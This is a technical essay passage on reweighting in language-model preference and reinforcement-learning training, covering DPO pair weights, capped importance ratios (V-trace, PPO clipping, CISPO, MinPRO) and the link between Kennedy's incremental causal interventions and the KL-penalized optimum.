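Preference data allow a finer choice, because a developer can weight each pair separately. Suppose one response beats another with probability $p$, and the loss counts its wins with weight $a$ and its losses with weight $b$. With unlimited labels, training minimizes

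$$-a\,p\log q-b\,(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the win probability that the model implies. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q=\frac{a\,p}{a\,p+b\,(1-p)}.$$

If $a=b$, then $q=p$ whatever the weight. A well-specified Bradley–Terry model can match every pair's true probability, so weights that don't depend on the label don't change its fit. The weights can depend on the prompt, both responses, or even the current policy, as long as training treats them as constants at each step. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by lowering the weights on heavily weighted pairs.

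Weights that depend on the label, such as MetaAPO's, do change the fit. With a weight of 2 on wins and 1 on losses, a response that people prefer 60 percent of the time appears to win 75 percent of the time. This adds $\log 2\approx 0.69$ to its true reward lead of 0.41. DPO divides reward differences by $\beta$ when it converts them to log-probabilities, so at $\beta=0.1$ the odds of this response against the other are $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times too high.

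In a misspecified model, even weights that ignore the label can change what the model learns. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a single-parameter policy that can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. With ten comparisons of each pair, the policy trained with DPO gives the best response 48 percent of the time. With 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and only five of each other pair, it gives the best response 21 percent of the time, less often than either of the others. The average reward falls to 0.895, below the 1.0 from choosing at random. Weighting one kind of pair ten times as heavily as the others would have the same effect as collecting ten times as many comparisons of that pair.

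The Bradley–Terry model can be wrong, for example when a dataset mixes people with different tastes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a case with three responses in which raising one response's share of the data from 2 to 4 percent reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with complete coverage and unlimited data. Consistent with this, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model, that DPO moves probability toward responses that are more common among the preferred than among the rejected. Pair weights change both frequencies, so no choice of weights, including equal weights, is neutral when preferences are mixed.

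### Weighted preference optimization

The best-known method of this kind is weighted preference optimization (WPO). Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues designed it in *WPO* (2024) to make old preference data behave more like fresh data. They imagine drawing pairs of responses from the current policy and keeping the pairs for which the dataset has a label. Each pair would then appear in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities, so WPO multiplies the pair's DPO loss by such a product.

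The probability of a whole response is too small and variable to use directly. WPO instead uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long responses aren't penalized for their length. It also divides each token's probability by the probability expected for a token sampled from the policy. This keeps the weights of the policy's own responses close to 1, even on prompts where the policy spreads its probability over many tokens.

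Swapping the preferred and rejected responses leaves the product unchanged, so the weight does not depend on the label. In a well-specified model with unlimited labels, WPO therefore has the same optimum as DPO. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), which describes WPO for use in speech models, likewise notes that WPO changes how much each pair contributes but keeps DPO's relative-margin objective.

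Any gain must then come from limited data or from a model that cannot fit every pair. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, averaged over five training runs, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate over DPO's from 20.6 to 24.4 percent with a Mistral model and from 28.2 to 33.8 percent with Llama 3 8B. Without the adjustment for the policy's uncertainty, the Mistral figure was 22.0 percent, so the adjustment accounted for more than half of that gain. Adding responses from the model itself and from GPT-4 Turbo helped more than reweighting. It raised plain DPO to 37.9 percent with Mistral and 44.2 percent with Llama, and WPO then added 4.1 and 1.6 points. Reweighting cannot add comparisons that the dataset lacks, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO does not close the gap with on-policy training.

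Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by only one of its responses. Weighting by the rejected response worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting by the preferred one did worse than plain DPO in most settings. They conclude that rejected responses should come from the current policy and that this matters less for preferred ones.

Another explanation is possible, because both one-sided weights depend on the label. Suppose two responses have weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and people prefer the more likely one 60 percent of the time. Weighting by the preferred response raises that share to 75 percent, which reinforces the policy's existing tendency, while weighting by the rejected response lowers it to 43 percent, which reverses the preference. The experiment therefore changed both the objective and the emphasis on on-policy data, and cannot separate their effects. Since most pairs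 have only one label, the distortion would have to act through similar pairs, and its size in practice is unclear.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) questions whether WPO's weight imitates fresh data, because the weight leaves out how likely the responses were under the policy that wrote them. The weight would be correct only if that policy had made every response equally likely. Responses that the old policy wrote often are already common in the data, and WPO also weights them heavily if the current policy favours them. The proper correction is an importance weight, which *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) brings into DPO and related methods. Like WPO's weight, an importance weight that covers both responses in a pair does not depend on the label, and it does not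 change the optimum of a well-specified model. If the model is misspecified, the importance weight makes it fit best on the pairs that the current policy would produce, while WPO's weight favours a mixture of what the old and current policies tend to write.

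## Capped importance weights, from V-trace to language-model training

In a DPO loss, an importance weight only changes how much each comparison counts. Reinforcement learning on old responses depends on these weights more heavily, because they enter the estimate of a policy's value. Suppose the data policy $\mu$ wrote $n$ responses to a prompt, and each has a reward from a reward model or an answer checker. The standard estimate of the value of a target policy $\pi$ is

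$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\mu(y_i)}\,r(y_i).$$

This is correct on average, but a single rare response can dominate it. The usual remedy is to cap the weights at some threshold $\tau$. Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, worked out the cost. In the notation used here, the capped estimate has a bias of

$$-\sum_{y:\;\pi(y)>\tau\mu(y)} r(y)\,\big\{\pi(y)-\tau\mu(y)\big\},$$

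and its variance is at most $\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)^2]/n$. A lower cap tightens the limit on the variance but brings more responses into the sum. If the cap rises with the sample size, but more slowly than $n$, both bias and variance vanish in the end. Ionides recommends $\sqrt n$ as a good general choice, which works like the shrinking thresholds in the catheterization study.

In the three-response example, A, B and C have data probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With 100 responses, the $\sqrt n$ rule sets the cap at 10. The policy "always C" has a true value of 2, but the cap cuts its weight from 100 to 10 and its average estimate from 2 to 0.2. "Always B" has a weight of 3.4, which is below the cap, so its average estimate stays at the correct value of 1 and is higher than the estimate for "always C".

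The cap improves the estimate for "always C", reducing its typical (root mean squared) error from 2.0 to 1.8, but it makes the decision much worse. Without a cap, C appears in 63 percent of samples and wins in almost all of those. With the cap, C wins less than 1 percent of the time. Ionides wanted an accurate estimate of one quantity, such as the likelihood of an epidemic model, whereas training searches for the policy with the highest estimate. Under the $\sqrt n$ rule, C moves ahead on average once there are more than 2,500 responses, and the cap has no effect from 10,000 on. A fixed cap of 10 returns B however much data there is.

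Other methods adjust the largest weights less crudely than capping does. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari et al., 2024) fits a curve to the upper tail of the weights and uses it to stabilize the extreme ones. The fit also provides a diagnostic for unreliable estimates.

### When rewards are negative

Capping pulls estimates toward zero. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) gives the limiting case, in which a cap of zero makes every estimate zero. If no reward is negative, zero is the lowest possible value, so capping can only make a policy look worse than it is. This error is cautious because it penalizes policies that rely on responses that are rare in the data.

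Now let the rewards of A, B and C be −3, −2 and −10. "Always A" and "always B" have weights below 10, so their estimates are correct on average. The estimate for "always C" averages $0.01\times10\times(-10)=-1$, which makes the worst response look like the best. Dropping responses with weights above 10 would make the error larger, because "always C" would then score 0.

Adding 10 to every reward changes only the zero point, but the capped estimates become 7, 8 and 0, which correctly rank B first. When answers are marked right or wrong, a developer can choose rewards of 1 and 0. Preference data have no natural zero, because the Bradley–Terry model determines only differences in reward, so the result of capping can depend on an arbitrary constant in the reward model. Many training methods also subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, to reduce noise. This makes below-average rewards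 negative, so capping understates both the benefit of rare good responses and the harm of rare bad ones.

### The policy that V-trace evaluates

In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing agents by having many machines play while a central learner updated the policy. By the time a record of play reached the learner, its policy was often several updates ahead of the one that had played the game. Their correction for this, V-trace, caps the importance weights, and they showed exactly what the capped weights estimate.

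For a single decision, V-trace adjusts its value estimate $V$ until the average weighted error is zero:

$$\sum_y \mu(y)\,\min\!\Big(\tau,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\Big)\big(r(y)-V\big)=0.$$

Multiplying the minimum by $\mu(y)$ turns it into $\min(\tau\mu(y),\pi(y))$. Solving for $V$ then gives the expected reward of the policy

$$\pi_\tau(y)=\frac{\min(\tau\mu(y),\,\pi(y))}{\sum_{y'}\min(\tau\mu(y'),\,\pi(y'))}.$$

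V-trace therefore gives the correct value of a policy that lies between the data policy and the target. Suppose the target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the cap is 10. The cap limits each probability to 10 times the data policy's, which leaves A and B unchanged and cuts C to 0.1. Dividing by the total of 0.5 gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the value falls from 1.4 to 0.8. A cap of 1 lowers it to 0.54, and as the cap approaches zero, the value falls toward the data policy's 0.31.

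Because of the division, adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every estimate, so the zero point no longer matters. V-trace correctly values "always C" at 2, or at −10 with the negative rewards. It can still rank other policies wrongly. A policy that gives A 15 percent of the time and C 85 percent is worth 1.7, but V-trace with a cap of 10 values it at 0.8, below "always B" at 1. This would mislead a developer choosing between those two policies, although "always C" would still rank first.

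In games with many moves, V-trace has a second cap, on the weights that determine how much a later reward changes the value estimates at earlier moves. Espeholt and colleagues show that this cap affects how fast the estimate converges but not the value it converges to.

### Capping, dropping and PPO's clipping

Language-model training now has a similar lag. Generating long answers is slow, so developers produce them in large batches and update the model several times on each batch, often while other machines generate the next one. The ratio $w=\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ then drifts from 1, and methods differ in how they treat extreme values.

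CISPO, a method for training reasoning models, caps the ratio inside the gradient and treats it as a constant, so a response whose ratio exceeds the cap still affects the update, but with limited strength. Another approach is to drop tokens or whole responses when the old and new policies differ too much, just as trimming drops patients in causal inference.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses the word "clipping" for something else. It maximizes the average of

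$$\min\big(w\,A,\;\mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage, or the reward minus a baseline, and "clip" moves $w$ to the nearest point in the range. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a good response stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 20 percent likelier than under the data policy, and a bad one stops once it is more than 20 percent less likely. Some descriptions say that the gradient vanishes everywhere outside this range. But the minimum keeps it active where an update has gone the wrong way, for example where a bad response has become much more likely.

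The next table applies each treatment to the three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and no baseline. It assumes unlimited data from the original data policy and a model that can represent any policy.

| Treatment of the ratio | Population optimum |
|---|---|
| Uncapped | Always C |
| Cap of 10 in the value estimate | 90% B, 10% C |
| Dropping responses with ratios above 10 | 90% B, 10% C |
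| Cap of 10 in the gradient | 80% B, 20% C |
| Every ratio replaced by 1 | 94% B, 6% C |
| PPO clipping with ε = 0.2 | Any policy with at least 34.8% B and 1.2% C |

With a cap in the value estimate, raising C's probability above 10 percent doesn't increase the estimate, so the remaining probability goes to B. With a cap in the gradient, the pull toward C stays at $0.01\times10\times2=0.2$ once C's probability passes 10 percent. The pull toward B equals B's probability, and the two pulls balance when C reaches 20 percent. PPO's objective is flat once B and C have each gained 20 percent, so it doesn't determine a single policy.

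All the treatments except the first change the optimum when the data stay fixed. If the current policy instead writes new responses each round, every ratio starts again at 1, and the cap or clip mainly limits the size of each step. If C's probability can grow by at most 20 percent of its current value per round, it needs at least 22 rounds to rise from 1 to 50 percent. This works only if C keeps appearing in the samples, so it cannot repair a structural violation.

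The effect of capping the importance ratio in the gradient, or setting it to 1 everywhere, also depends on the kind of reward. If every answer is either right or wrong, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, so either change affects which correct answers the model makes more likely but not whether it reaches a perfect score. With graded rewards from a preference model, either change can make training settle on a mediocre response.

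### One token or the whole prefix

Most methods give each token its own ratio, $\rho_t$, instead of using one ratio for the whole response. This ratio compares the two policies' probabilities of that token given the text before it. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) shows that the exact weight for token $t$ is the prefix ratio $\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_t$. The token ratio leaves out how likely the current policy is to write the preceding text.

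Leaving out the earlier ratios changes the weight on each prefix but keeps it positive. By the same reasoning as in Kallus's lemma, this reweighting does not change the best next token if the model can choose freely after every prefix. It can change the result when prefixes share parameters, as they do in a language model.

A second omission matters even for an unrestricted model. The exact formula uses the advantage under the current policy, but the recorded reward depends on how the old policy finished the response. Suppose a solution can open with a standard method, which succeeds 60 percent of the time, or a clever one, which always succeeds if the right step follows. The old policy took that step only 10 percent of the time. With token ratios and fixed data, training favours the standard opening because its average recorded reward is 0.6, compared with 0.1 for the clever one. The best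 policy would use the clever opening and the right step, for a reward of 1. The same error occurs with prefix ratios applied to recorded rewards. New responses would correct it if the clever opening still appears, because the model would by then have learned the right step.

A ratio for the whole response avoids both omissions but varies enormously, because it is the product of the token ratios. In *Advantage Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observe that such ratios typically shrink with length, so long responses count for less, and they welcome this as an incentive for concise reasoning. Without a cap, the average ratio is still 1 at every length, because a few enormous ratios make up for the many small ones. A cap lowers those few, so it discounts long responses even when they are no worse than short ones. If the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed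 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a cap of 1 lowers the average weight to 0.62 for responses of 100 tokens and 0.11 for responses of 1,000.

### Experiments with old responses

The recent language-model experiments described here all use tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, rather than preference-based rewards. They show which ways of handling the weights keep training stable, but they only weakly test whether a method changes the optimum, because any policy that answers everything correctly is optimal.

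#### Separate rules for right and wrong answers

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) starts from REINFORCE, an algorithm that raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its reward. Suppose right answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. Without importance weights on old data, the algorithm can improve its objective without limit by pushing the probability of a single wrong answer toward zero, which eventually ruins the model. The paper's method, TOPR, weights wrong answers by $\min(\pi/\mu,1)$, so the updates against a wrong answer get smaller as it becomes unlikely. Right answers always get a weight of 1, because an importance weight near zero would make the model very slow to learn a right answer that it now rarely gives.

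With right-or-wrong rewards, the population optimum never gives a wrong answer and gives right answers in the same proportions as the data policy. With graded non-negative rewards, the optimum is the data policy reweighted by reward, so in the three-response example it gives B 94 percent of the time.

Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As training moved further from the data policy, unweighted REINFORCE got much worse and PPO stopped improving. DPO did better but remained well below TOPR, which had no KL penalty. After several rounds of new data and some curation of the examples, their 8-billion-parameter models performed as well as a 70-billion-parameter model.

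They also found that a baseline, a constant subtracted from every reward, has a different effect off-policy. When the current policy generates the responses, the baseline leaves the average update unchanged. With old data and no importance weights, a positive baseline pushes the current policy away from the data policy, and a negative one pushes it toward the data policy.

#### Delayed batches and prefix ratios

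Lei and colleagues tested how well several methods perform on stale data. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 17,000 mathematics questions with integer answers, making 16 updates per batch. They held each batch in a buffer for a set number of batches before using it. With a delay of two batches, the responses came from a policy 32 to 47 updates old. Their method, MinPRO, replaces the product of the earlier tokens' ratios with the smallest of those ratios, multiplies this by the current token's ratio and caps the result at 5. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

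| Method | Treatment | No delay | Delay of 2 | Delay of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token ratios, PPO clipping | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSPO | Geometric mean over the response, PPO clipping | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| CISPO | Token ratios, cap of 5 | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| M2PO | PPO-style clipping designed for stale data | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| MinPRO | Smallest earlier ratio times the token's own, cap of 5 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |

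Capping held up much better than ordinary clipping, probably because clipping discards many tokens when the policies are far apart. But the scores come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same benchmarks, so they don't show what happened later in training. CISPO's training eventually collapsed even without a delay.

Lei and colleagues also tried the full product of ratios, the weight their theorem requires, under the same cap. With a delay of four it scored 52.7, below CISPO, which does not correct for the prefix. The smallest ratio, used in MinPRO, is a biased substitute, but it reduces a token's influence whenever the current policy would have been unlikely to write some part of the preceding text. MinPRO still scored 57.2 with a delay of 16.

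#### An average over the trajectory

*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, by Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), derives the same exact correction but replaces the product with its geometric mean, $(\rho_1\cdots\rho_t)^{1/t}$. If every token is 1 percent more likely than before, the geometric mean is 1.01 regardless of the response's length. Their method, TAPO, then applies PPO clipping with a range that narrows from 20 percent at the first token to 0.03 or 0.04 percent at the end.

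The geometric mean is a poor importance weight, because the current token's ratio has almost no effect on it late in a response. It probably works better as a test of how far the two policies have drifted apart. A mean of 1.01 near the end of a long correct answer would be far outside the clipping range, and the token would contribute nothing to the update, so in practice this clipping is close to trimming tokens.

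Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 750 steps, making eight updates per batch. On four mathematics competitions, TAPO averaged 41.0 percent, compared with 40.5 for the best competing method, 35.1 for GSPO and 27.7 for GRPO. On programming problems, TAPO scored 58.6 percent and GRPO 52.4. In separate runs, training with the exact product was highly unstable, and removing samples whose product lay outside roughly 0.67 to 1.49 did not prevent collapse. Training also collapsed with TAPO's ratio when clipping was removed, so the averaging alone does not explain the result.

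#### Accepting or rejecting each token

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses rejection sampling, which draws from one distribution by filtering samples from another. At each position, let $M$ be the largest ratio for any possible next token. The method accepts the recorded token, whose ratio is $w$, with probability $w/M$. Accepted tokens follow the current policy's distribution, so they get a weight of 1, while rejected tokens keep their ratio $w$. To save computation, the method searches for $M$ only among the old policy's ten most likely tokens.

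The paper describes setting the accepted weights to 1 as free of bias. That holds if training uses only the accepted tokens, but not if it also keeps the rejected ones. The average weight of a token with ratio $w$ is then

$$\frac{w}{M}\cdot 1+\Big(1-\frac{w}{M}\Big)w=w+\frac{w(1-w)}{M}.$$

With $M=2$, a ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.125 on average, and a ratio of 0.5 becomes 0.625. The method pulls every weight toward 1, which partly undoes the correction.

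It performed well nonetheless. These are average scores on four mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base, with the same training data throughout.

| Treatment of token ratios | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction (weight of 1) | 47.3 |
| Token ratio with no limit | 48.1 |
| PPO clipping (GRPO) | 49.1 |
| Dropping tokens where the policies differ too much (DPPO) | 49.5 |
| PPO clipping with a higher upper limit (DAPO) | 51.2 |
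| Rejection test added to GRPO | 52.6 |
| Capping (CISPO) | 54.4 |
| Rejection test added to DAPO | 55.1 |

The rejection test also helped on questions that required a search tool, raising GRPO's average from 45.9 to 47.8 percent. When the researchers increased the number of updates per batch from 4 to 16, accuracy fell with and without the test but remained higher with it.

The ranking of capping and dropping differs between experiments. Here CISPO beat DPPO by five points, but in the experiments by Cai and colleagues, which used the same base model and training questions, DPPO scored 39.0 percent and CISPO 30.5. The two papers used partly different benchmarks, but the order is also reversed on the 2024 AIME competition benchmark, which both used. The settings seem to matter as much as the choice between capping and dropping, so a lead of a point or two in any of these tables is little evidence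 that one method is better.

#### Replay with a separate proximal policy

*RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces POPO, a method that deliberately reuses old responses. Like DAPO, POPO discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. It replaces them with recent mixed groups from earlier steps, whereas DAPO generates answers to more questions.

Each replayed response involves three policies: the old one that generated it, $\mu$; the one at the start of the current step, $\pi_{\text{old}}$; and the one now in training, $\pi$. POPO multiplies two token-level probability ratios. The first, $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$, corrects for the age of the data and is not clipped. The second, $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, is clipped as in PPO. The clipping therefore limits how far each step moves from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, without holding the model near $\mu$, which is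 older and usually worse.

On Countdown, an arithmetic game, Mao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each version of the objective. Treating replayed answers as if the current policy had written them led to collapse, and clipping relative to $\mu$ slowed learning. The full method reached 60.4 percent accuracy with 205,000 generated answers, compared with 51.6 percent for GRPO with 205,000 and 61.5 percent for DAPO with 877,000. Replay worked only with recent data, and training collapsed when answers were drawn at random from a buffer ten times as large. The weights correct only for the change of policy, not for the selection of mixed groups, which gives some questions more weight than others.

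### A loss that needs no weights

With a KL penalty, a developer can avoid importance weights altogether. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, use the identity behind DPO, that at the KL-penalized optimum $\pi^*$ the quantity

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

is the same for every response to a prompt. Their method, AGRO, minimizes the variance of this quantity over the responses in the data, with the trained policy in place of $\pi^*$. If the data policy can produce every response that the reference policy can, the variance is zero only at $\pi^*$, whatever the proportions in the data. Adding a constant to all the rewards has no effect either.

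In a small simulation with data from the reference policy, AGRO converged to $\pi^*$, while an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty and no importance weights did not. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, AGRO's population optimum would give C 4.7 percent of the time, as $\pi^*$ does, and no cap or clip would shift it. But a response that makes up 1 percent of the data contributes little to the variance, so a small dataset would still leave its probability uncertain. Tang and colleagues, too, tested the method on mathematical reasoning, not on preferences.

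## Incremental interventions and the KL penalty

Capping importance weights makes training evaluate a different policy from the one the developer intended. The developer can instead start by choosing a policy that stays close to the data. *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (Kennedy, 2018) develops this approach for causal inference. The KL penalty in fine-tuning leads to a policy of the same form, but this form guarantees overlap only under a condition that preference data often fail to meet.

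### Multiplying the odds of treatment

The average treatment effect compares a world where everyone receives the treatment with one where nobody does. In *Incremental causal effects*, Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021) point out that both worlds may be impossible. They discuss a study of whether counselling and similar services reduce re-arrests among people on probation. Some must attend as a condition of their probation, and others are extremely unlikely to go. A realistic programme, such as help with transport costs, would make attendance more likely for many people without making it certain.

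Kennedy's incremental intervention describes a change of this kind. It multiplies everyone's odds of treatment by the same number $\delta$, which the analyst chooses. A propensity score $e(x)$ becomes

$$q(x)=\frac{\delta\,e(x)}{\delta\,e(x)+1-e(x)}.$$

With $\delta=1.5$, a person's 25 percent chance of treatment (odds of 1 to 3) becomes 33 percent (odds of 1 to 2). A 50 percent chance becomes 60 percent, 5 percent becomes 7.3 percent, and 1 percent becomes 1.5 percent.

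The intervention doesn't change the treatment of people with a propensity of zero or one, so the analyst never needs to know how they would have fared otherwise. Kennedy therefore needs no positivity assumption, but still needs unconfoundedness. For everyone else, the importance weight is $\delta/(\delta e+1-e)$ if treated and $1/(\delta e+1-e)$ if untreated. If $\delta$ is above 1, both weights lie between $1/\delta$ and $\delta$. At $\delta=1.5$, a treated person with a propensity of 0.01 gets a weight of 1.49, compared with 100 under inverse probability weighting.

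Trimming also leaves people with extreme propensities alone, but it does so with a sharp cutoff. Bonvini and colleagues explain that this cutoff makes the trimmed effect hard to estimate when the analyst has to learn the propensities with flexible methods, since a small error can move a person across it. The incremental formula instead changes smoothly with the propensity.

Incremental interventions are also closely linked to overlap weights. The derivative of $q$ with respect to $\delta$ at $\delta=1$ is $e(1-e)$. If everyone's odds of treatment rise slightly, the average outcome therefore changes in proportion to $\mathbb{E}[e(X)(1-e(X))\tau(X)]$, where $\tau(x)$ is the effect on people with characteristics $x$. Dividing by the change in the treatment rate gives exactly the overlap-weighted effect. In the catheterization study, the overlap-weighted estimate of 6.5 points therefore also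 means that if doctors had become slightly more willing to catheterize every patient, each 100 additional procedures would have led to about 6.5 additional deaths within 30 days. This interpretation holds even if the patients with the largest weights were not the ones about whom doctors were unsure.

### Incarceration and marriage

Kennedy applied the method to the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, which has followed Americans aged 12 to 16 at the first interview. The analysis covered 4,781 participants who had reported delinquent behaviour at the start. The treatment was incarceration in each year from 2001 to 2010, and the outcome was whether the person was married in 2010.

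An earlier analysis compared fixed ten-year histories, such as prison in every year or in no year. Overlap fails for many of these histories, because someone serving a long sentence cannot be free the next year and others have practically no chance of going to prison. There are also 1,024 possible histories, so the analysis assumed that only the total number of years in prison mattered. When the model let the effect differ from year to year, the standard weighting method produced no estimates.

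The incremental version asks how many people would have married if the odds of incarceration had been higher or lower every year.

| Odds of incarceration | Married in 2010 | Odds ratio for marriage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 29.7% | 1.01 (0.95 to 1.08) |
| Unchanged | 29.4% | – |
| Doubled | 28.1% | 0.94 (0.87 to 1.00) |
| Multiplied by four | 23.6% | 0.74 (0.59 to 0.91) |

Cutting the odds to a quarter gave the same result as halving them. Kennedy calls this strong evidence that incarceration reduces marriage, but the test for any effect over the whole range gave a p-value of 0.049, so the description seems too confident. On a logarithmic scale, the interval for quadrupled odds is about three times as wide as the one for doubled odds, probably partly because the weights multiply over ten years. The largest possible weight is 1,024 when $\delta=2$ and about a million when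 $\delta=4$, although few people would have weights close to these maximums.

These estimates describe what might happen if incarceration became more or less common. They don't show how prison affects a particular person's chance of marrying, or whom a judge should send to prison. Kennedy concedes that incremental effects are "more descriptive than prescriptive". An analyst could search for the $\delta$ with the best average outcome, but a single $\delta$ above 1 raises everyone's odds of treatment, including those of people whom the treatment harms.

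### Tilting a continuous exposure

Many exposures are amounts, such as a dose or a number of advertisements. Schindl, Shen and Kennedy (2024), in *Incremental effects for continuous exposures*, extend the method by multiplying the density of each amount $a$ by $e^{\lambda a}$ and rescaling:

$$q_\lambda(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{\lambda a}\,\pi(a\mid x)}{\int e^{\lambda s}\,\pi(s\mid x)\,ds}.$$

Statisticians call this exponential tilting, and actuaries have used it since the 1930s. If $a$ can only be 0 or 1, it reduces to Kennedy's formula with $\delta=e^\lambda$. Exposure levels with zero density keep zero density, whereas adding a fixed amount to everyone's exposure could move people to levels that never occur in the data. *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024) shows that the tilted distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the observed distribution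 among all distributions with the same average exposure.

Schindl and colleagues calculate how much precision is lost by doing without positivity. With exposures scaled to run from 0 to 1, the best achievable worst-case error behaves as though the sample had $n/\lambda$ observations instead of $n$. This rate requires some density near the end of the range toward which the tilt pushes. If the density falls toward zero there, the loss of precision can be much greater. The estimand is well defined without positivity, but estimating it precisely still requires data where the tilted distribution puts its weight.

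Their application uses data on political advertising in 16,265 American ZIP codes in states where the 2008 presidential race was not competitive. Residents still saw advertisements when their television market crossed into a competitive state. Some amounts of advertising never occurred, so the density of advertising amounts had gaps. Tilting upward from $\lambda=0$ to 5 raised the estimated average contribution per person from about \$2.00 to \$2.20, with most of the increase below $\lambda=1$. Tilting downward lowered the estimate by considerably more than tilting upward raised it.

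### A different δ for each person

In *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2024) learn whom to treat by letting $\delta$ depend on a person's characteristics $x$. Their policies treat a person with probability $\delta(x)e(x)/\{\delta(x)e(x)+1-e(x)\}$, and the goal is to find the function $\delta(x)$ that gives the best average outcome. People with a propensity of zero never receive treatment, however much it might help them.

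The method offers less protection against practical violations of overlap than the paper's title suggests. If $\delta(x)$ can take any value, the policy can give anyone with a propensity strictly between 0 and 1 any chance of treatment. If it almost always treats a person with a propensity of 0.01, the weight is again nearly 100. The paper's theorems therefore assume that $\delta(x)$ is bounded. A fixed bound keeps the weights small but changes which policy is best. With a limit of 10, a person with a propensity of 0.01 cannot have more than a 9.2 percent chance of treatment, however strong the evidence that the treatment works.

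Zhao and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 people, half of whom had propensities below 0.06. Policies had to treat two groups at nearly equal rates, although people in one group had about 1/22 the odds of treatment of otherwise similar people in the other. Three standard methods, which learned fixed yes-or-no rules, did worst. The incremental policies did best when they were evaluated with an outcome model, alone or combined with weights. With weights alone, the results varied widely. All the methods sometimes produced very poor policies, which the researchers attribute to the optimization algorithm.

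They found the same ordering with records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals, training on 500 patients and testing on 2,000. The researchers simulated the outcomes because nobody could know how patients would have fared on a treatment that people like them almost never received. Both experiments compare randomized policies with fixed rules. Randomizing makes it easier to equalize treatment rates between groups, so some of the advantage may be unrelated to overlap.

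### From odds to the KL penalty

In fine-tuning, the KL penalty produces an individual $\delta$ automatically. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the KL-penalized optimum for a single prompt by the method of Lagrange multipliers. The probabilities must sum to one, so the derivation adds a multiplier $\nu$ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\nu=0.$$

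Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\,e^{(\nu-\beta)/\beta}.$$

The last factor is the same for every response, so it only scales the probabilities to sum to one. The optimum $\pi^*$ is therefore proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. It is unique because the objective is strictly concave, as *EXACT* (2026) notes in its version of the proof.

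Now suppose there are only two responses. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for $\pi^*(y_1)$ by $e^{r(y_2)/\beta}$ gives

$$\pi^*(y_1)=\frac{\delta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\delta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)+1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)},\qquad \delta=\exp\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is Kennedy's formula with the reference policy in place of the propensity score. With more than two responses, the optimal policy is an exponential tilt of the reference policy, with the reward in place of the dose and $\lambda=1/\beta$. It is therefore the policy closest to the reference in KL divergence among policies with the same average reward.

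In Kennedy's study, the analyst chooses $\delta$ and uses the outcomes only to evaluate the result. Under the KL penalty, the reward difference determines $\delta$, so the odds rise most where the benefit is greatest. This makes the tilt prescriptive, but errors in the reward become errors in the policy. The KL penalty can also change the odds much more. For a reward difference of 1, $\delta$ is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$, whereas Kennedy considered values between 0.2 and 5.

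### A small β brings the violation back

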